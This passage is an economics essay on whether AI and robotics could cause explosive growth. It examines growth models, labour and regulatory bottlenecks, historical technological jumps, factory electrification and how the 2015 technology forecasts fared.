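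The value of 0.3 is based on studies of how readily companies replace workers with equipment, which almost always find an elasticity below 1. Spending on computers also suggests a low elasticity. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, companies would probably have spent a growing share of their income on it. However, most of these data predate the boom in AI data centres.

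### What past automation implies

To estimate how much automation has contributed to growth, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and date when machines took over each one. By this estimate, machines did 33% of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Machines also improved at their tasks about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. Growth therefore came mainly from moving tasks from people to machines. If companies had automated no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened, even if machines had kept improving at the same rate at the tasks they already did.

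Jones and Tonetti then project this process forward. In their model, automation helps produce new ideas, which lead to more automation, so growth speeds up, but very slowly if machines keep improving at their past rate. Their January 2026 draft estimated that output per person would be only 4% higher in 2040, and 19% higher in 2060, than if growth had stayed constant. They warned that these numbers would change, and their March draft lowered the 2060 figure to 13%. In May, Jones (2026) raised it to 15% in slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Jones and Tonetti issued another version in November, so the percentages may have changed again.

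If all machines instead improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040 in the March draft, or reaches 13% in the May slides. In the model, incomes then become infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Incomes can't actually be infinite, so the model no longer describes a possible economy at that point.

In the long run, the last few per cent of tasks matter most. If people always have to do 3% of them, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. If machines take over every task, growth accelerates without limit. But if machines improve at their past rate, the two paths look the same for about 75 years. Slow growth in 2050 therefore wouldn't show that weak links were permanent.

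The least certain part of the method is its use of ChatGPT to date past automation. If the true rate was half the estimate, the machines' advantage over people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The historical data also contain no technology that could learn many different jobs at once, as general-purpose AI might.

### When feedback overcomes the bottlenecks

Weak links slow growth, and so does the increasing difficulty of finding good ideas. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) examines when automated research can overcome the second problem. It describes two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one field of research helps other fields, as when better chips help software research. In the economic loop, higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together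 outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

Neither loop has to sustain the pace of progress alone. Suppose each doubling of technology takes twice as much research as the last. To keep up the pace, each doubling has to at least double the rate of research. If better tools make researchers 60% more productive and higher income pays for 30% more of them, research rises 2.08-fold, which is just enough.

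In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors leads to a singularity, or infinite growth, within six years. Davidson and Halperin's team found that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if task automation advances fast enough.

Jones and Tonetti's model has a similar threshold. It depends on the strength of the feedback between ideas, automation and output, which is approximately

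(people's yearly improvement + yearly automation rate / (1 − σ)) / yearly economic growth,

where the automation rate is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Above 1, growth keeps accelerating even if the population stays the same size. The full model gives 0.95 for the economy's past record and 2.06 for the computer industry's. The first figure is so close to the threshold that a small change in the assumptions could push it over. With an elasticity of 0.5 instead of 0.3, the formula gives 1.3.

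The two papers therefore differ less in theory than in how quickly machines will take over tasks. The six-year result starts from fully automated software research, whereas Jones and Tonetti start from past decades, in which machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. METR found that AI at Anthropic still needs people for the most important research, so the six-year period has not begun.

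### If physical work takes longer

Automated software research would still leave people doing most physical work. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara (2025) treats cognitive and physical tasks separately, assuming that physical skills need much more computing power. In Bara's example, there is enough computing power to automate all cognitive work after about 11.5 years and all physical work after about 92. In between, people do the physical work and earn half of all income.

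The 80-year gap follows from assuming that an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as an hour of cognitive work, and that the supply of computing grows by about 22% a year. If the supply doubled every year, the 92 years would shrink to 27. The ratio of ten million also looks too high, since the robot model π0.7 runs on a single data-centre processor.

Bara's example is more useful for understanding wages than growth. It uses an elasticity of 1, so output grows by about 10% a year even while people do all the physical work. With an elasticity of 0.3, the fixed supply of human labour would soon nearly stop growth.

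### Could freed workers fill the gap?

Binder replies to the weak-link argument that workers freed by automation would do the remaining tasks while engineers automated them. This is the case in which housebuilding rises twentyfold. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blogger who heard Jones speak goes further and argues that the elasticity hardly matters once the remaining weak links are things like energy instead of human labour. The blogger expects robots to match people at general work by about 2030 and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040. Nearly all of the blogger's disagreement with Jones is about when those robots will arrive.

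Until they do, the reply depends on how many workers can move to the remaining tasks. If only one in ten of the 95 freed housebuilders could do them, 14 or 15 people would share five tasks, and output could rise about 2.9-fold instead of twentyfold. Each of the five tasks would also need more workers. If one required a licence and gained none, the builder couldn't finish any more houses, even if the other four gained workers.

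Retraining workers can take too long to keep up with fast growth. American electricians usually spend four or five years as apprentices. In an economy that doubled every year, demand for electrical work could rise 16-fold before the first new apprentices qualified. AI could shorten the training by guiding beginners through each job, as long as employers and inspectors accepted the results. Workers may also live far from the new jobs. A former office worker in Manchester would need a visa and a new home to repair power lines in Texas. Companies could build new factories where the freed workers live, but mines have to be where the ore is.

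Extra workers help least with deciding what to make and checking the result. For example, doubling the number of managers wouldn't halve the time it takes to make a decision. A commenter on *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit on economic growth?* notes that Google credited AI with 30% of its new code but only a 10% gain in coding speed.

The engineer who started that discussion points out, in Binder's favour, that a hospital MRI scanner can cost over $1 million, largely because skilled people design and build the specialised equipment behind it and the makers sell few units. Some equipment shortages therefore come from shortages of skilled labour, which AI could relieve. Binder's reply is most convincing for simple jobs that AI can teach quickly in places where many people already live, and much weaker for licensed trades and remote sites.

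### Why the two sides measure different things

Binder measures physical output, while most economists forecast GDP, which weighs each product by how much people spend on it. Services that need human workers have a large weight in GDP, and automation can increase that weight. A nursery can't double the number of children each carer looks after, but it has to raise wages to keep its staff as other employers pay more. This is Baumol's cost disease. FAI's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) gives the example of televisions, which have become cheaper while health care and child care have become more expensive. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) concludes that growth may depend on what is essential but hard to improve.

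Physical output and GDP can grow at enormously different rates. Suppose people spend 20% of their money on manufactured goods and the rest on human services. If factories double their output every year for five years while services stay the same, physical output grows to 32 times its starting level. GDP only doubles if goods keep their 20% share of spending. If that share halves each year as goods get cheaper, GDP rises by about 31% over the five years.

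*From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), a column in The Korea Times, makes a similar calculation and predicts that AI will do little for care, construction or hospitality. Manufacturing, law and banking make up roughly 20% of the US and British economies, so doubling productivity in all three would raise total output by only about 20%. This estimate is reasonable for AI without capable robots, but it assumes that construction stays manual, which is disputed.

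Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect AI's abilities to keep rising very quickly, but consider 4% to 5% a much more reasonable baseline for annual GDP growth over the next 10 to 15 years than 10% or more. Growth of 4.7% would still double incomes in 15 years. They argue that double-digit growth would require fast automation across the whole economy, buyers who keep spending heavily on automated products, and enough demand and investment to absorb the output. AI would also have to speed up research dramatically without causing cyberattacks that destroyed much of the gain. They have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

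Low GDP forecasts are less plausible for an economy that reinvests most of its output, because GDP also counts the robots and factories that companies buy. If investment made up half of all spending, as it might in a race between countries, fast physical growth would raise GDP much sooner. Physical output is a better guide to how many weapons or power stations a country can build, while GDP is closer to what its people can afford, including services that only people provide.

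### Rules and public consent

Some tasks stay slow because people want them to. A new factory may need a grid connection, imported parts, safety certificates for its machines and a planning permit, which can require a public hearing that more robots wouldn't shorten.

Waiting slows growth but doesn't stop it. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the typical US power project completed in 2023 took nearly five years from requesting a grid connection to starting operation. If everything an economy built had to wait five years, a growth rate of 0.8 a year would fall to about 0.24 under the simplified equation used for construction delays, and output would still double about every three years. Some factories could avoid the queue by generating their own power.

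A fixed limit on yearly approvals would prevent exponential growth in the number of factories. If a country's inspectors can approve only 100 factories a year, the country can add no more than that, however many robots it has. Certification could also delay the software updates that let a fleet of robots improve quickly. If each new version of a control model took three months to certify, and inspectors handled one version at a time, the fleet could get only four updates a year. Governments could use AI to speed up such reviews, but they would first have to trust it with safety decisions.

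Governments and workers can also block the spread of technology. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts went on strike in October 2024 partly over the automation of ports. Opposition could grow before most people see any benefit. Jones points out that weak links delay the gains from AI but may bring the harms sooner, because an attacker needs to damage only one link, such as the financial system, to cause great losses.

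Rules on factories may do little to slow software. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) quotes an argument that regulation could easily delay AI in medicine or law, but that automated AI research would be enough to start rapid progress anyway. Using the resulting designs to increase physical output would still require permits and factories.

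The main reason to doubt that restraint would last is the competition Binder expects between states. That competition would undermine restraint only if automating brought a large advantage soon. A government gives up little by waiting if output in 2060 is only 13% above its earlier trend, but it gives up a lot with even a short delay if output doubles every year.

Competition also creates restrictions, since rivals block one another's access to chips and machinery. A government has to survive elections and protests as well as compete with rivals, and it may care more about voters who lose their jobs than about a foreign factory. States might also agree on limits, because mines and power stations are much easier to count than copies of a program. Even a state determined to build quickly may not come close to doubling its output every year. According to the engineer's post on speed limits,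 China's electricity production grew by about 14% a year from 2004 to 2007, a rate that doubles production in a little over five years.

### The trigger: human work that shrinks faster than output grows

This link would take effect when the human work needed for each unit of output fell faster than output grew. The total would then shrink even as production expanded:

total human hours = output × human hours per unit.

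If an industry's output grows by 25% a year, the labor hours per unit have to fall by at least 20% a year to keep it from needing more workers. If output doubles every year, they have to fall by at least half. Otherwise, the industry's growth eventually depends on how fast it can recruit and train people.

To measure this, auditors could follow one production chain from ore to finished robots and record the human hours at every stage, including repairs, inspections, permits and remote help. The chain would meet the trigger if its output grew by at least 25% a year for three years while the hours fell in every kind of work that still needed people. A fall in total hours wouldn't be enough, because a shortage of one kind of specialist can hold up the whole chain.

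As of December 2026, no public accounts follow a whole chain in this way. The nearest figures are Jones and Tonetti's estimates of the share of tasks that machines take over. In US private business, the share of tasks still done by people has fallen by about 1.7% a year, while the economy has grown by about 3% a year. In the computer industry, that share fell by 4.2% a year between 1987 and 2017, while productivity alone grew by 12.8% a year.

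## How abrupt past technological change was, and how earlier forecasts fared

Jones and Tonetti's automation rates are averages over decades, which could hide sudden jumps. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, looked for such jumps in 38 historical trends in technology, from the height of buildings to the price of books, in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020).

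### How to measure a jump

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains how the researchers chose their cases. They collected about ninety suggestions, many from people who answered questions on Facebook and Quora or responded to a reward offer, and others from searching Google Images for graphs showing abrupt change. They then picked measures that seemed likely to contain a jump and had enough data.

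For each new data point, they calculated how long the earlier trend would have taken to get that far. For a trend that rises by a steady amount each year,

size of jump in years = (new value − last value) / earlier progress per year − years since the last value.

Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, show how this works. The first one, discovered in 1911, had to be colder than about 4 kelvins (degrees above absolute zero). By 1986 the record was 35 kelvins, an average rise of 0.41 a year. A new ceramic reached 93 kelvins in 1987. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* therefore gives a jump of

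(93 − 35) / 0.41 − 1 ≈ 140 years.

The size of the jump, measured in years of earlier progress, depends on which years define the earlier trend. The record temperature was already about 23 kelvins in 1973 and rose by about 0.9 kelvins a year from then until 1986. At that rate, the jump would equal about 60 years of progress. To allow for uncertainty about the trend, a researcher also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning clearly outside any reasonable reading of the earlier trend.

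### What the large jumps had in common

The researchers found 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of them of at least 100 years. Most came from sparse or noisy data. Only ten events caused a robust jump of over 100 years, and Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes them all:

- the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables
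- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun, a German cannon of the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the intercontinental missile
- the 1987 superconductor

Jumps were most common in single features of a product, such as a ship's size. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years' progress, compared with 0.7 for the others, possibly because a builder can push one feature a long way by giving up others. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and lost money for years. The first Atlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed after about a month.

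A jump can also happen when gradual progress crosses a threshold. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909, but it couldn't cross an ocean. Aeroplanes then improved for 16 years without affecting the Atlantic speed record. In 1919 a converted bomber had the range to cross without stopping, and flew about four times as fast as the best liner. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* measures this jump as 351 years of progress at past rates. Robot sales could jump in a similar way if robots became fast enough to pay for themselves in many jobs at once.

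Jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Grace counts 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. After 1987, for example, the superconductor record rose by 5.7 kelvins a year. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump in one measure would be a warning of more fast progress.

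Some famous inventions caused no jump in the measures researchers checked. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in US deaths from syphilis. AlexNet, the 2012 model that helped start the boom in neural networks, was only a few years ahead of a short trend in image recognition. Chess programs improved smoothly from 1984 to 2018.

### How likely is a jump?

Twelve of the 38 trends AI Impacts studied, or 32%, contained at least one large, robust jump. That share is too high to use as a base rate for technology in general, because the researchers deliberately looked for trends with jumps, and AI Impacts describes it as at best an upper bound.

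In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a blogger tries to avoid this problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that nobody had compiled with jumps in mind. Twelve seemed to show a big jump. The blogger guesses that a third of those, or 4 of the 50 (8%), would prove large and robust on closer study. But these judgements came mostly from reading encyclopedia entries, and a list of notable inventions may still contain more jumps than a random sample would.

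The trends that AI Impacts studied averaged about one large, robust jump per thousand years. At that rate, someone who followed 20 independent measures for ten years would have an 18% chance of seeing at least one. The true chance is probably lower because of how the researchers chose the trends. But it could rise, since the blogger notes that past rates might apply only while humans do the research.

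### Why factories were slow to gain from electricity

A sudden invention can also have gradual effects. Thomas Edison's company opened its first central power stations in the early 1880s, but electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in factories around 1900. They took about two more decades to reach half, according to the economic historian Paul David (1990).

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how motors on individual machines replaced this system between 1880 and 1930. At first, many owners kept the shafts and used each electric motor to drive a group of machines. This saved energy, but energy was only 0.5% to 3% of production costs. Moving materials accounted for more than 20% of the average factory's wage bill. To cut that cost, owners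 had to give each machine its own motor and arrange the machines in the order of the work, which was easiest in a new single-storey building.

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, argue that factory owners waited to switch to electric power mainly because their old factories still worked. Suppose an old factory costs $10 million a year to run. A new electric one would cost $8 million a year to run, plus $3 million a year to pay for the building and machines. The owner saves $1 million a year by keeping the old factory until it wears out, even though the new one is more efficient.

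For about three decades, US manufacturers' output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year. It then grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, rising 76% in total. If there were only one figure per decade, AI Impacts' method would count this as a jump of about 47 years, because the same rise would have taken 57 years at 1% a year instead of 10. With yearly figures, each year's growth would be less than five years ahead of the old trend, which is too little to count as a jump.

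Electricity was only one cause of the 1920s surge in productivity. Studies cited in *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) attribute between a quarter and half of the growth to it. Mass immigration from Europe had also ended, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. This gave companies a strong reason to use labour better.

Damron examined records of individual factories in North Carolina, where the share of cotton mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. Factories that switched became more productive than those that didn't, so individual owners could benefit well before the whole industry did. Water-powered mills were slower to switch than steam-powered ones, probably because they had invested more in their old equipment. Corporations switched more readily than partnerships or individual owners, who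 may have found it harder to borrow. Being near a hydroelectric plant also made switching more likely, but only within 30 kilometres. Robot buyers could face the same three obstacles: existing factories that still work, a lack of finance and a limited power supply.

### The productivity J-curve

Official statistics can make such delays look worse than they are. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, point out that companies adopting a broadly useful technology must also invest in things that national accounts measure poorly, such as new skills and ways of working. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first and too high later, which gives the curve its J shape.

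Suppose 100 workers make 100 machines a week. Their employer then has ten of them spend a year redesigning the factory around robots. Output falls to 90 machines a week, and productivity seems to drop by 10%, because the statistics don't count the new design as a product. After the redesign, the 100 workers make 120 machines a week. Productivity seems to have risen by a third in a year, but output is only 20% higher than before the redesign began, and part of that gain comes from the uncounted design work.

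Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that, after correcting for such investments in computer hardware and software, US productivity was 15.9% higher than the official figure at the end of 2017. In a 2018 working paper, they found that the effects of AI were still "small but growing".

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021 and found that US factories that adopted AI became less productive and less profitable at first, especially those of older businesses. They also bought more industrial robots. Factories that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster, but this comparison includes only surviving factories, so it may overstate the gain.

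Conventional robots seem to raise output fairly quickly. *Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2021) found that Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots raised their output by 20% to 25% within four years. Humanoid robots are still too rare in productive work for a similar study.

The evidence for a whole economy is weaker. In February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times that US productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025 and that the gains from AI were starting to show, but one year of strong growth can have many other causes. An early fall in productivity doesn't prove that gains will follow either, since a technology that never raises productivity would produce the same fall.

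### How the 2015 forecasts fared

The World Economic Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015) asked executives and experts, mostly from the information technology industry, when 21 "tipping points" would occur. It received 816 responses, and the average dates ranged from 2018 to 2027. The averages left out everyone who answered "never", which made the group look more confident than it was. The table covers eight items on robots, 3D printing, connected sensors and AI.

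| Threshold | Average date | Expected by 2025 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First robotic pharmacist in the US | 2021 | 86.5% | Unclear: robots prepare medicines, but none is a licensed pharmacist |
| One trillion sensors connected to the internet | 2022 | 89.2% | Very probably missed: about 20 billion connected devices |
| First 3D-printed car in production | 2022 | 84.1% | Unclear: cars on sale have printed parts, but are not printed whole |
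| First transplant of a 3D-printed liver | 2024 | 76.4% | Missed: no reported case |
| 5% of consumer products 3D-printed | 2025 | 81.1% | Missed by a wide margin |
| AI performs 30% of corporate audits | 2025 | 75.4% | Unclear: auditors use AI, but people remain responsible |
| Driverless cars are 10% of cars on US roads | 2026 | 78.2% | Missed: well under 1% |
| First AI on a company's board | 2026 | 45.2% | Reached in 2025 |

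If the percentages in the third column had been accurate probabilities, about six of the eight events would have happened by 2025. Only one clearly did, though a generous reading of the unclear items would raise the total to four. That one was an AI system joining a board of directors, which fewer respondents had expected by 2025 than any other event. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced in October 2025 that an AI system had joined its board with a vote.

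Some thresholds were too vague to score. A San Francisco hospital already had robots preparing medicines in 2011, four years before the survey. Whether the number of sensors reached a trillion depends on how many each device contains, but 20 billion devices would need an average of 50. The 3D-printing forecast missed by much more. The industry earned roughly $15 billion in 2024, equal to about 0.1% of global manufacturing value added.

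The Kazakh fund needed only software and a decision to put an AI on its board. Ten per cent of American cars is nearly 30 million vehicles, and Americans buy about 16 million new cars a year. Even if a tenth of new cars had been driverless, putting that many on the road would have taken about 18 years.

Like Schwab's book, the World Economic Forum (2015) used "tipping point" to mean becoming mainstream, so the forecasts provide little evidence about feedback loops. Four of the eight items don't meet that definition, since a first liver transplant or a first board seat is a single event. Growth can also be self-sustaining and still miss a forecast threshold. A fleet of 5,000 driverless cars that paid for its own expansion and doubled every year would take more than 12 years to reach 10% of American cars.

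### What was missing from the past cases

The historical record suggests that single measures can occasionally jump, but that change across an economy is much slower. This is a good reason to doubt that a better robot or AI model would transform manufacturing within a year or two. Even during the wartime production surges, factories needed people to build and run the machines.

None of these cases involved machines that could replace the workers who build machines. Electric motors made factory workers more productive, but people still had to make the motors, put up the new buildings and rearrange the equipment. Robots able to do that work could shorten the wait that David described. In the factory example, the owner kept the old plant because a new one would cost $11 million a year. If robot labour halved the yearly cost of the building and machines to $1.5 million, the total would fall to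 $9.5 million, and the owner would save money by replacing the old plant immediately. Cheaper construction could also make it easier to finance new factories and extend the power grid, though owners might still have to wait for permits or scarce materials.

No economy has had machines that could build other machines without people, so nobody has been able to test how they would affect the pace of change. Machine tools have helped make other machine tools for over two centuries, but people have always run and repaired them. The slow pace of past change is therefore a good guide for as long as people do most of the building, but not to how fast an economy would change once machines did that work.
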